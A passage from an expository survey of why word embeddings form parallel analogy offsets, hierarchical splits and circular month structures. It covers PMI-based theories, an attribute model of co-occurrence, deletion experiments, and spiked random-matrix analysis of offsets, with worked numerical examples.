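Arora and colleagues checked their assumption on Wikipedia. In their own vectors, the average singular value was about 3 times the smallest, and in CBOW, a variant of word2vec, it was about 10 times the smallest. Eigenvalues correspond to the squares of these numbers, so the ratios become roughly 10 and 100. The noise-reduction theorem only needs the ratio to stay bounded, so a broad spectrum weakens its guarantee without refuting it. The larger gap is that the theorem assumes the equal ratios, apart from noise, so it explains how parallel offsets survive compression but not why text produces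 them.

### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, made no assumptions about how vectors are spread through space. In their terms, "king" paraphrases the pair {man, royal} if the words near "king" have the same probabilities as the words that appear where "man" and "royal" occur together. For the standard analogy, {king, woman} has to paraphrase {queen, man}. Writing PMI(queen) for the whole row of the table that belongs to "queen", they proved that

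PMI(queen) = PMI(king) − PMI(man) + PMI(woman) + paraphrase error + dependence error

For each neighbour χ, the paraphrase error is the logarithm of p(χ | queen, man) / p(χ | king, woman). The dependence error measures how far the words in each pair are from occurring independently, and the contributions from the two pairs can cancel.

The identity is exact, so the explanation depends on its errors being small. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured these errors on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs they needed, such as "king" with "woman", appeared together within a window of five words. For the analogies whose pairs did appear together, they ranked all 100 million word pairs by how well each paraphrased the first pair. The pair from the true analogy ranked in the millions for nearly every relation.

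Allen and Hospedales assumed a corpus large enough for every small set of words to occur together, and more text would fill in some of the missing counts. But word2vec vectors trained on the same small corpus, with the same window, solved analogies at the usual rate. Word2vec learns only from pairs of words, so an explanation that depends on what appears near two words at once relies on information the model never uses.

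### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues start from psychological experiments in which people describe words by listing features. In their model, every word is a list of d binary attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. Let M(i, j) = P_ij / (P_i P_j), the ratio whose logarithm is the PMI. In the simplest version, where both values of every attribute are equally common, M(i, j) is a product with one factor per attribute:

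- 1 + s_k if words i and j agree on attribute k
- 1 − s_k if they differ

The strength s_k lies between 0 and 1. An attribute with strength 0 has no effect on which words occur together.

The model implies equal ratios. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so all the other factors cancel in the ratio p(χ | king)/p(χ | queen). For a female χ, this ratio is (1 − s)/(1 + s), where s is the strength of gender. The ratio p(χ | man)/p(χ | woman) has the same value.

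The product form also makes M easy to solve. M is a Kronecker product of d small tables, each with two rows and two columns. To build it, one takes the first small table, replaces every entry with that entry times the whole second table, and carries on in this way through the list. The eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are products of the eigenvectors of its parts, and the eigenvalues multiply. Each small table has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2 and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 2s_k, so M has one mode for every subset of the attributes:

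- The empty subset gives a constant mode, in which all words have the same value.
- A subset with one attribute gives a mode that sorts words by that attribute.
- A larger subset gives a product mode, in which a word's value is the product of its attribute values, each +1 or −1.

The eigenvalue of a mode is 2^d times the strengths of the attributes in its subset.

### An example with two attributes

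Let royalty have strength 0.6 and gender 0.3. "Man" and "woman" agree on royalty and differ in gender, so their entry is 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12. The full table is:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.08 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| woman | 1.12 | 2.08 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| king | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2.08 | 1.12 |
| queen | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.12 | 2.08 |

The eigenvalues are 4 for the constant mode, 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for royalty, 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 for gender and 4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.72 for the product of the two. A word's coordinate along a mode is half the square root of the eigenvalue, with a plus or minus sign:

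| | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −0.77 | −0.55 | 0.42 |
| woman | 1 | −0.77 | 0.55 | −0.42 |
| king | 1 | 0.77 | −0.55 | −0.42 |
| queen | 1 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

With two dimensions, "man" and "woman" have the same vector, as do "king" and "queen". A third dimension separates the words in each pair by the same offset, (0, 0, 1.10), so king − man + woman equals queen.

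With the fourth dimension included, the four words no longer form a parallelogram. The offset from man to woman becomes (0, 0, 1.10, −0.85) and the offset from king to queen becomes (0, 0, 1.10, 0.85), and the cosine between them is only 0.25. Adding the man-to-woman offset to king now gives a point 1.70 from queen but 1.39 from king, so a search that keeps all four words as candidates returns king.

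Yang and colleagues' formula for shape and colour gives the same cosine, (1.2 − 0.72)/(1.2 + 0.72). In the attribute model, this simplifies to (1 − 0.6)/(1 + 0.6), which depends only on the strength of royalty. The gender offsets therefore become less parallel as royalty gets stronger, regardless of the strength of gender.

A product mode is always weaker than each of its attributes, so a word2vec-style model trained on M would learn it after both of them. The model can still learn it before an unrelated attribute. If three attributes have strengths 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the product of the first two has strength 0.56, which is greater than that of the third attribute. Any model with enough dimensions to capture all three attributes therefore also captures this product.

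Korchinski and colleagues therefore find nearly perfect analogies from M only when the strengths are small and similar to each other and the vectors have at most d + 1 dimensions. If the strengths vary widely, as they seem to in real text, product modes mix with single attributes and analogies get worse as dimensions are added.

### Why the logarithm helps

Taking the logarithm of M turns the product over attributes into a sum. For two words whose values on attribute k are a and b, each +1 or −1, the term for that attribute is

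½ log(1 − s_k²) + γ_k ab, where γ_k = ½ log[(1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k)]

No term in log M involves more than one attribute, so log M has no product modes, only the constant and the d single attributes. Each word's vector is therefore a linear function of its attributes plus a constant. If the vectors have enough dimensions to include all the attributes, the offsets are exactly parallel, whatever the strengths.

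In the four-word example, the royalty and gender eigenvalues of log M are 2.77 and 1.24, and the product eigenvalue is exactly zero. The constant mode has a negative eigenvalue, which a model with one vector per word can't represent, but this doesn't matter because a value shared by all words drops out of every offset. The bounded table M*, which the simplified word2vec model learns and which is close to PMI, lies between the two but much nearer to the logarithm:

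| Table | Royalty | Gender | Product | Cosine of the gender offsets, all modes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| M* | 2.57 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| log M | 2.77 | 1.24 | 0 | 1 |

The result still holds when one value of an attribute is more common than the other. If royal words are rarer than others, log M gains terms that depend on a single word's attributes, but it still has no products. The result also holds in an extended version of the model where some words have no value for an attribute, as "table" has no gender. The contrast between male and female keeps its eigenvalue, up to small corrections, and a weaker mode appears that separates neutral words from gendered ones.

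### What Wikipedia shows

Korchinski and colleagues built word vectors of different lengths from Wikipedia co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words and tested them on the Google analogies. Vectors built from the logarithm of M were more accurate than those built from M at every length, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew. The eigenvalues of M on Wikipedia are also broadly spread, as the model predicts when attributes differ widely in strength.

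This fits the model, but the logarithm may also help for another reason. A pair that occurs a thousand times as often as chance has an entry of 1,000 in M but only 6.9 in log M. A few strong pairs therefore dominate the fit to M, so taking the logarithm would help even if product modes played no role. Looking for product modes among eigenvectors computed from real text would test the model more directly.

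The logarithm also diverges for pairs that never occur together, so Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 to every entry before taking it, which keeps any result from falling below about −4.6. In the attribute model, all entries are positive and known exactly, and log M is the ideal table. In real text, M* has most of the benefit of the logarithm without the large negative entries that degrade direct factorisation of PMI.

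### Noise, missing words and deleted pairs

Real text departs from the attribute model in many ways. To find how much disturbance the parallel offsets can withstand, Korchinski and colleagues compare the size of the disturbance with the eigenvalues. Adding a symmetric matrix Δ to a table moves no eigenvalue by more than the norm of Δ, the largest factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. A mode also roughly keeps its direction if Δ is small compared with the gap between the mode's eigenvalue and the others. Two attributes of nearly equal strength may blend, but a linear mixture of attributes still gives parallel offsets as long as the vectors include both.

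Independent noise is weak compared with the eigenvalues of the attributes. An attribute's eigenvalue in log M is 2^d γ_k, which grows in proportion to the number of words, because every word carries the attribute. Noise with standard deviation σ has a norm of about 2σ√(2^d), which grows only with the square root of the number of words. With eight attributes of strength 0.5, and therefore 256 words, each attribute has an eigenvalue of about 141. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as many of the entries in log M, has a norm of about 32. With twelve attributes and 4,096 words, the eigenvalue is about 2,250 and the noise norm is about 128.

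In simulations with noise of this size, the analogies held when the vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They failed when the vectors had so many dimensions that the noise modes together were about as strong as the attributes. This happens at around 2^(d/2)/σ dimensions, which is on the order of 16 for the smaller vocabulary.

The model's vocabulary is also unrealistic, because it contains a word for every combination of attributes. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 words, which removes about 98% of the entries in the table, and added a little noise. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least twelve dimensions. Deleting words can't alone stop the remaining offsets from being parallel, since the entries for the other words don't change and still contain no products. But it shrinks the eigenvalues in proportion to the number of words, while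 the norm of the noise shrinks only in proportion to the square root of that number. With about 614 words left and noise of 0.1, an attribute of strength 0.5 still has an eigenvalue of about 337, while the norm of the noise is about 5. The eigenvalue stops clearly exceeding the noise only when the number of words approaches the number of attributes.

The most surprising case is the deletion of every direct example of a relation. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, removed all sentences that contained both words of a pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal", and trained word2vec on what was left. In a harsher version, they removed every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, so "Lisbon" could not appear with "Japan" or "Tokyo" either. These are the accuracies on Wikipedia:

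| Relation | Full text | Pairs removed | Any two listed words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 61.9% | 54.6% | 55.5% |
| Capitals of all countries | 66.8% | 48.1% | 51.4% |
| Currencies | 31.4% | 28.5% | 25.3% |
| US cities and states | 19.7% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Family and gender | 78.1% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| Nationality adjectives | 95.9% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Average | 59.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% |

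A model can thus learn the offset from "man" to "woman" even if the two words never share a sentence in its training text. This is hard to explain with theories that require an exact fit to the co-occurrence table. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem, for example, the distance between two words depends on how often they occur together, and it becomes infinite if they never do. A compressed model can't store each entry separately, so it estimates the missing entry from the rest of the table.

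The attribute model explains why this works. Deleting the pairs for one attribute changes a single entry in each row. With eight attributes of strength 0.5, every deleted entry is about 2.1. Korchinski and colleagues bound the norm of the change by the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is about 34 here. Because each row has one changed entry and all these entries are equal, the actual norm is only 2.1. In this symmetric case the attribute modes keep their directions. The eigenvalue of the affected attribute rises from 141 to 143, and the others fall to 138. "King" differs from "queen" in its association with every gendered word in the vocabulary, and the entry for the pair itself is only one of these associations.

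Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on Wikipedia by setting the entries for the matching pairs to zero, and accuracy hardly fell. A similar result holds for the months of the year, which form a circle in embedding space. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues removed all sentences that mention two months and found that the circle survives at moderate dimensions, because many other words also vary with the season.

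Capitals are the clearest exception in Chiang and colleagues' results. On UMBC, a corpus of web text, accuracy for all capitals fell from 49.4% to 31.3%. Adding new sentences to restore each word's frequency raised it only to 32.7%, so lower word frequency wasn't the main cause. For the capital of Spain, the model trained without the pairs ranked Barcelona and Valencia first and Madrid fifth. It still placed the answer among large Spanish cities but had lost much of the information that distinguishes the capital. Deletion probably hurts capitals more because thousands of words reflect gender, but few reflect the link between a particular country and its capital. The eigenvalues behind that link would then be smaller, so the same deletion would do more damage.

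### Where the attribute model falls short

In the noise-free model, offsets for the same concept have a cosine of 1. In real word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found an average of only about 0.3 for inflections. If an offset consists of a shared part and a part specific to each word pair, and the specific parts are unrelated, a cosine of 0.3 means the specific part accounts for 70% of the squared length. The attribute model describes only the shared part. The specific part includes differences that no other pair in the gender list has, such as "queen" also being a rock band and a chess piece.

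Independence is another strong assumption. If gender affects the neighbours of royal words differently from those of common words, the logarithm no longer removes the product mode. Karkada and colleagues therefore state the result for attributes that are only weakly correlated. Attributes can also depend on each other. For example, "has feathers" distinguishes birds from other animals but does not apply to verbs. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses the same kind of table to analyse such hierarchies, and the work on months uses it for continuous attributes.

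Words with several senses break the model differently, because their counts mix the neighbours of all senses. Suppose that half the uses of "bank" are financial and half concern rivers, and that "loan" appears near the financial sense 8 times as often as chance and near the river sense one eighth as often. The PMI values for the two senses are 2.08 and −2.08, which average zero. But the ratio for the whole word is the average of 8 and 1/8, about 4.06, which gives a PMI of 1.40. The sum over attributes therefore holds for each sense but not for the word, because PMI takes the logarithm after the ratios have been averaged.

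Ethayarajh and colleagues give this as a reason why the analogy "open is to closed as high is to low" is unlikely to work in vector arithmetic, even though it makes sense to a reader. Researchers sometimes have to separate a word's senses by hand before the expected geometry appears in the counts. For its table of months, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) counts "may" only where it means the month.

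## When do analogies become solvable, and does the geometry later degrade?

A word2vec-style model starts to solve a type of analogy once it has learned the handful of modes that encode the concept. As it then learns hundreds of weaker modes, the offsets for that concept become less parallel, but the standard accuracy score often stays high. Karkada and colleagues found this by studying offsets for the Google analogy set in vectors computed directly from Wikipedia's target matrix M*.

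### Model size in place of training time

This method needs no checkpoints because, in the solvable model, a large model stopped early has nearly the same vectors as a smaller one trained to the end. A graph of some property against the number of dimensions d therefore also shows how the property changes during training. A word's coordinate along a mode is the same in every model large enough to include that mode, so deleting the last 512 columns of a 1,024-dimensional embedding table gives the 512-dimensional model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* builds its vectors in the same way.

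Only the horizontal axis differs, because weaker modes take longer to learn. If the kth mode's eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k and the starting variance is a millionth of the largest eigenvalue, the hundredth mode takes about eight times as long to learn as the tenth.

The equivalence assumes tiny starting weights, equal weighting of every word pair, and early alignment of the random weights with the modes. Karkada and colleagues derived this alignment but did not fully prove it. With realistic starting weights, the equivalence is only approximate. In the example above, when the hundredth mode is half learned, mode 91 is about 69% learned and mode 111 about 31%, whereas a 100-dimensional model has fully learned mode 91 and has not learned mode 111 at all. But mode 50 is fully learned and mode 200 is only 2% learned, so the equivalence is accurate enough for trends that extend over hundreds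 of modes.

This account is less reliable for ordinary word2vec. Karkada and colleagues tested their two simplifications separately on 41 million tokens of contemporary American English and news. The quartic approximation hardly changed how the modes grew, and the clean separation between them came from the reweighting. Under word2vec's usual loss, the weights also began to diverge late in training, when the model would be learning the weak modes.

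### An offset is a sum of a few modes

Real offsets lie between two extremes: one mode per concept, which would make a concept's offsets parallel in a single step, and random mixtures of all the modes, for which no particular moment in training would matter. Karkada and colleagues took the differences between past tenses and participles, such as went − going, averaged them over many verbs, and measured how much of the average lay along each mode. A handful of the strongest modes contributed most of it.

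The closest words include "government", "appointed" and "established" for one of these modes, "produced", "exports" and "sold" for another, and "announced", "subsequently" and "reign" for a third. Karkada and colleagues interpret many of these modes as related to history or change over time. This reading of the word lists is informal but plausible, because an encyclopedia describes past governments and reigns mostly in the past tense. The researchers found a similar concentration for gender, plurals, adverbs and comparatives.

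Parallel structure therefore arrives in steps. In an invented example, all the offsets for one concept share a component of squared length 1 along each of modes 5, 20 and 60. Each offset also has a part of its own, unrelated to that of any other pair, with an average squared length of 0.03 along every mode. The typical cosine between two offsets is then the shared part divided by the total:

| Modes learned | Shared part | Pair-specific part | Cosine between offsets |
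|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 59 | 2 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 3 | 1.80 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 3 | 6.00 | 0.33 |

The cosine between offsets jumps whenever the model learns one of the three shared modes and declines between these jumps. After mode 60, it can only fall. The decline should be slower in real vectors, because their coordinates along weaker modes are smaller. Product modes, which encode combinations of attributes, can also make offsets less parallel.

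Much of the pair-specific part, which Karkada and colleagues call noise, is accurate information about individual words. The model's fit to the text keeps improving as it learns these details, even though the offsets become less parallel.

### Separating the shared direction from the noise

To measure the two parts in real vectors, one can stack the N offsets for a relation as the rows of a matrix R. Each entry of the N × N Gram matrix G = RRᵀ is the inner product of two offsets. If all the offsets are identical, G has a single nonzero eigenvalue. If they are equally long and all at right angles to one another, its N eigenvalues are equal.

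Karkada and colleagues found that real offsets closely resemble a spiked random-matrix model, which has the form

G = ΞΞᵀ + μ a aᵀ

Here Ξ is a matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero, a is a fixed unit vector, and μ is the strength of the shared direction. The noise Ξ produces a bulk of eigenvalues whose distribution follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. If μ is large enough compared with the noise, one eigenvalue, called the spike, lies outside the bulk.

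For large matrices with more dimensions (d) than offsets (N), the bulk eigenvalues range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)² times their average, where γ = N/d. With 30 word pairs and 256 dimensions, the range is 0.43 to 1.80 times the average. Unrelated offsets can produce an eigenvalue almost twice the average, so only a considerably larger one is evidence of a shared direction.

The eigenvalues of the analogy data formed a bulk and one spike across relations and model sizes. The spike corresponded almost entirely to the average offset, which alone accounted for more than 90% of the largest eigenvalue in every category. This supports treating the average offset as the concept direction.

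The evidence for the exact shape of the bulk is weaker. The theory describes very large matrices, but there were only about 30 pairs per relation, so about 29 eigenvalues to compare with the predicted curve. The curve also fitted only after Karkada and colleagues replaced the true number of dimensions with an effective number that they chose by hand:

| Relation | Dimensions | Effective dimensions |
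|---|---|---|
| Past tense and participle | 128 | 63.9 |
| Past tense and participle | 256 | 76.9 |
| Past tense and participle | 512 | 84.4 |
| Past tense and participle | 1,024 | 90.9 |
| Male and female | 256 | 50.4 |
| Noun and plural | 256 | 52.8 |
| Adjective and comparative | 256 | 83.4 |
| Adjective and adverb | 256 | 98.4 |

The adjustment is substantial. Using 76.9 dimensions instead of 256 widens the predicted bulk for 30 pairs from 0.43–1.80 to 0.14–2.64 times the average.

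Karkada and colleagues suspect that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. A standard calculation shows that this could produce effective dimensions of the right size. If the noise variance along mode k falls as 1/√k, 256 modes spread the eigenvalues about as much as 152 equally noisy modes would. If it falls as 1/k, the spread matches that of only about 23 equally noisy modes. The hand-fitted effective dimensions lie between 23 and 152.

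*How Does Attention Help?* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that the eigenvalues of a large pretrained word-embedding table also form a noise bulk with a few outliers, and that the bulk follows a generalised Marchenko–Pastur law for uneven noise. However, this result is for the whole table of vectors, not the offsets for one relation.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Karkada and colleagues summarise the strength of the spike as

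signal-to-noise ratio = largest eigenvalue × rank / trace

The rank of G is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, and the trace is their sum, so the formula divides the largest eigenvalue by the average nonzero one. It doesn't require a fitted curve, so the doubts about the effective dimension don't affect it.

With 30 word pairs, if the spike is 60 and the other 29 eigenvalues are each 2, the trace is 118 and the ratio is 60 × 30 / 118 ≈ 15.3. If the spike grows to 70 and the other eigenvalues grow to 6, the trace is 244 and the ratio is 70 × 30 / 244 ≈ 8.6. The shared direction is stronger, but the ratio has fallen by almost half because the noise has tripled.

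The ratio is closely related to the average cosine between offsets. If all N offsets are equally long and any two of them have the same cosine ρ, then G has one eigenvalue proportional to 1 + (N − 1)ρ and N − 1 eigenvalues proportional to 1 − ρ. Their average is proportional to 1, so for ρ below 1 the ratio is

1 + (N − 1)ρ

With 30 pairs, a ratio of 15.3 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.49, and a ratio of 8.6 to a cosine of 0.26. The ratio also depends on the number of pairs. With 60 pairs, a cosine of 0.26 would give a ratio of about 16, so relations can be compared fairly only if they have similar numbers of pairs. Like the average cosine, the ratio can be high merely because two classes of words occupy separate regions.

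### The ratio rises and then falls

Karkada and colleagues tracked the ratio across model sizes for five relations: country and nationality, male and female, verb tense, adjective and adverb, and antonyms. The ratio rose at first, as the models gained the modes that carry the relation, then fell as further modes added mostly noise. Normalising the vectors to equal length did not qualitatively change this pattern. Because increasing model size is equivalent to training for longer, the offsets in one large model should also be clearest partway through training.

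However, part of the rise follows from the ratio's definition. The largest eigenvalue can't exceed the trace, so the ratio can't exceed the rank, which is at most the smaller of N and d. In a one-dimensional model, the ratio is always 1. In the invented example with shared modes 5, 20 and 60, the cosine is highest when the model has learned five modes. With 30 word pairs, the ratio is about 4.5 at that point and keeps rising to about 21 at 30 modes, only because the rank is still growing. It then drops to about 11 at 200 modes. The fall is better evidence than the rise, because the rank is normally fixed at N once there are more dimensions than word pairs.

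Accuracy gives separate evidence of early improvement. In the earlier version of their paper, Karkada and colleagues observed that accuracy on a given relation rises abruptly from zero at a critical model size, which differs between relations. To predict this size, they started from a word, added a random vector drawn to match the statistics of the relation's offsets, and checked whether the nearest word was the right partner. The predictions were accurate, which suggests that the onset depends mainly on how the variation among offsets compares with the spacing between words.

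The spacing matters because the test accepts only one answer. A small model may place "queen", "princess" and "duchess" very close together. King − man + woman then lands near all three, but the model needs more modes to tell them apart. Offsets can therefore be fairly parallel before accuracy starts to rise.

Korchinski and colleagues also found that analogy accuracy on Wikipedia emerges at low dimension. In their simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strength, some attributes needed considerably more dimensions than others. When a relation becomes solvable therefore depends on its own modes, and analogies do not all become solvable at the same size or moment in training.

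Across the five relations, those with a higher peak ratio also had higher analogy accuracy. Karkada and colleagues call the peak a coarse predictor, which is fair given so few relations. The peak also doesn't reflect how far the ratio falls afterwards, but accuracy is surprisingly insensitive to that fall.

### Why accuracy can stay high

As the embeddings gain dimensions, the cosine between the predicted vector and the true answer drops sharply. But other words also move away from the answer, since every new mode adds a coordinate on which words can differ. Karkada and colleagues divided the cosine between prediction and answer by the highest cosine between the answer and any word outside the analogy. This ratio stayed roughly constant in large models.

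Suppose the prediction for the capital of Japan has a cosine of 0.9 with "Tokyo" in a small model and 0.6 in a large one. If the closest unrelated word has a cosine with "Tokyo" of 0.75 in the small model and 0.5 in the large one, the relative score is 1.2 in both. The prediction is much less accurate in the large model, but the score doesn't change because both cosines fall by the same proportion.

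The direction of the error also matters, because a wrong word beats the correct answer only if the error moves the prediction more than halfway towards that word. Suppose the error has length 2 and a wrong word is also at distance 2 from the answer. The wrong word wins if the part of the error pointing towards it is longer than 1. If the error is random and spread evenly over 100 dimensions, that part has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. Even 10,000 such words would cause a mistake only about 0.3% of the time. If the same error is spread over four dimensions, the standard deviation is 1 and each wrong word has a 16% chance of beating the answer. Real errors are less evenly spread and some wrong words are closer, so the difference is smaller in practice, but a large error is still less likely to cause a mistake when it is spread over many dimensions.

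The query words are an exception, because the error does point towards them. The distance from the prediction king − man + woman to king is the length of the offset woman − man, while its distance to queen is the length of the difference between that offset and queen − king. If the two offsets are equally long, the prediction is closer to king than to queen whenever the cosine between them is below 0.5.

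Fournier and colleagues measured average cosines well below 0.5 in word2vec vectors, which explains why the test nearly always fails if the query words remain as candidates. In the invented example, the cosine reaches 0.5 at 100 modes. Beyond that point, a scorer that kept the query words would usually return the wrong answer, while the standard scorer's results might not change.

Accuracy can still fall as weak modes accumulate. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted the entries for matching word pairs from the Wikipedia table, this created additional noisy modes, and the analogies eventually failed as the number of dimensions grew.

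## What order is predicted for hierarchical and cyclic concepts?

The theory predicts that a word2vec-style model learns the broad divisions of a hierarchy before the finer ones, so it separates plants from animals before birds from fish. It also predicts that the model arranges the months of the year in a circle and learns finer seasonal detail later. Researchers have found much of this geometry in fully trained models, but they still infer the order of learning from that geometry.

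### Words on a tree

Gender gives parallel offsets because it combines freely with other attributes, such as royalty. The distinction between birds and fish, however, is hierarchical and applies only to animals. WordNet, a database of English word meanings, records such hierarchies by linking each noun to a more general one, so "owl" leads to "bird", then "animal", then "organism".

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how co-occurrence on Wikipedia depends on the number of steps between two words on this tree. They used 11,735 nouns, after removing words whose main sense was unclear. The average entry of the target matrix M* fell roughly exponentially with distance d, and they fitted the curve

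f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d)

The average thus falls to about 29% of its previous value with each further step, from 1.97 for a word with itself to 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two, 0.05 at three and 0.01 at four. Individual pairs vary around these averages.

The main example is a tree of seven words. "Organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal". If each entry of M* depends only on the distance between the two words, "flower" and "tree" have identical entries with each of the other five words, so swapping them leaves M* unchanged.

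This symmetry determines the eigenvectors. One pattern assigns 1 to "flower", −1 to "tree" and 0 to the other five words. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 in the row for "flower", −1.80 in the row for "tree", and 0 in the other five rows, where the two contributions cancel. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80, and so is the corresponding pattern for "bird" and "fish".

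The contrast between "plant" and "animal" would also have a strength of 1.80 if it involved only those two words. But "flower" and "tree" appear more often near "plant" than near "animal", and the reverse is true of "bird" and "fish". Including these four words raises the strength to 2.71. The fitted curve gives seven modes in all:

| Mode | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words, with the same sign | 3.47 |
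| Plant, flower, tree against animal, bird, fish | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Mainly organism against the four most specific words | 1.73 |
| Plant, bird, fish against animal, flower, tree | 1.20 |
| Plant, animal against the other five | 1.06 |

Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for every perfect binary tree, in which each word above the bottom level has exactly two words below it. The strongest split of a larger subtree is always at least as strong as that of a smaller one, because the matrix describing the smaller split is one corner of the matrix describing the larger one, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. If the entries are also positive and fall with distance, the top mode gives every word the same sign, and the strongest split at each branching point puts each branch entirely on one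 side. The order also holds for trees with three or more branches at every node.

The theorem ranks only the strongest split at each branching point. The second plant–animal mode in the table, for example, is weaker at 1.20 than both finer splits. The real WordNet tree also branches unevenly, so its symmetry is only approximate. Because "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" have equal eigenvalues, a little noise can mix them, so one measured direction may contain some of each.

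### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction beyond one example, Nava and Wyart sampled perfect binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. They compared the k strongest directions predicted by the fitted curve with those of the words' actual vectors. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages k/15 for random directions. Comparing whole sets avoids the problem of mixed directions.

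They ran this test on 2,048-dimensional vectors computed from M* and on the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. A token's unembedding is the vector that the model multiplies by its final activation to score that token as the next one. In both cases the overlap was well above that for words shuffled across the vocabulary. It also exceeded the overlap in a stricter control, which kept the same 15 vectors but shuffled their positions in the tree. With seven-word trees, which allowed 144 roots, the overlap exceeded this control for most roots.

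The result was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Unembeddings are the easier case for the theory because each token has a single fixed vector, as in word2vec. The activations came from prompts that contained only the word itself, such as "Animal", so they may not represent how the models handle these words in sentences.

### Orthogonal refinements

Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch had already found hierarchical geometry in language models. Their explanation defines a concept direction by what it does when added to a model's activations. Steering from "bird" to "fish" should change which animal the model writes about, but not whether it writes about an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. They measured the cosine between the refinement and the parent vector and found it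 was close to zero, as expected.

Nava and Wyart applied the same measurement to Gemma 2B and to artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve. In both cases, the cosines clustered near zero and moved away from zero when the researchers assigned parents at random. Co-occurrence alone is therefore enough to produce the pattern.

The seven-word tree gives a small example of this. Let the vector for the concept "animal" be the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish". With inner products taken from the fitted curve, the cosine between bird − animal and animal is −0.04, an angle of about 92 degrees. The angle is close to 90 degrees partly because a group's deviations from its own average sum to zero, so their inner products with that average also sum to zero. Park and colleagues' estimator also takes account of how the words vary around the average, but the example suggests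 that near-orthogonality is weak evidence for a functional cause.

Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive the geometry. Their experiment doesn't establish this, since training could favour the same arrangement for functional reasons too. Interventions would be more informative. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) say the stronger causal test is whether an edit to one concept stays consistent with the rest of the hierarchy. They also extend the analysis to names that span several tokens, such as the baseball player "Babe Ruth", which Park and colleagues' method can't handle.

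### Why months form a circle

Some concepts vary continuously rather than by branching. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that how often two months occur together on Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them. January and March, for example, occur together about as often as June and August. Shifting every month by one therefore leaves the table of co-occurrences nearly unchanged, a property called translation symmetry.

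An invented table for the four seasons is small enough to solve by hand. Let the entry be 1.5 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and −0.1 for opposite ones. The pattern "winter minus summer" has eigenvalue 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, and so does "spring minus autumn". If these two patterns serve as axes, the seasons are at

- winter (0.89, 0) and summer (−0.89, 0)
- spring (0, 0.89) and autumn (0, −0.89)

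The points for the four seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. A weaker pattern, with eigenvalue 0.4, separates winter and summer from spring and autumn. It raises two opposite points and lowers the other two, which bends the circle into a saddle.

For the twelve months, the modes are waves around the year. Shifting a wave by one month doesn't change its frequency, so a co-occurrence table with translation symmetry maps each wave to one of the same frequency. Each frequency gives a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues, and the pair that completes one cycle per year places the months on a circle. If co-occurrence declines exponentially with the time between months, as it roughly does on Wikipedia, the eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises. The circle is then the strongest structure, and higher frequencies add the saddle and smaller ripples.

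Historical years follow the same logic, except that they don't wrap around from 2020 to 1700, so they form an open curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues also derived this curve. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks down there.

Places vary in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, the group modelled co-occurrence as an exponential function of the distance between the states' centres. The strongest predicted patterns vary slowly across the map, and word embeddings showed similar ones. A linear probe can read coordinates easily because a few slow patterns add up to a good approximation of latitude or longitude. The upper bound on the probe's squared error falls in proportion to 1/r for years and 1/√r for places, where r is the number of components the probe may use. Halving this bound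 takes about twice as many components for years and four times as many for places.

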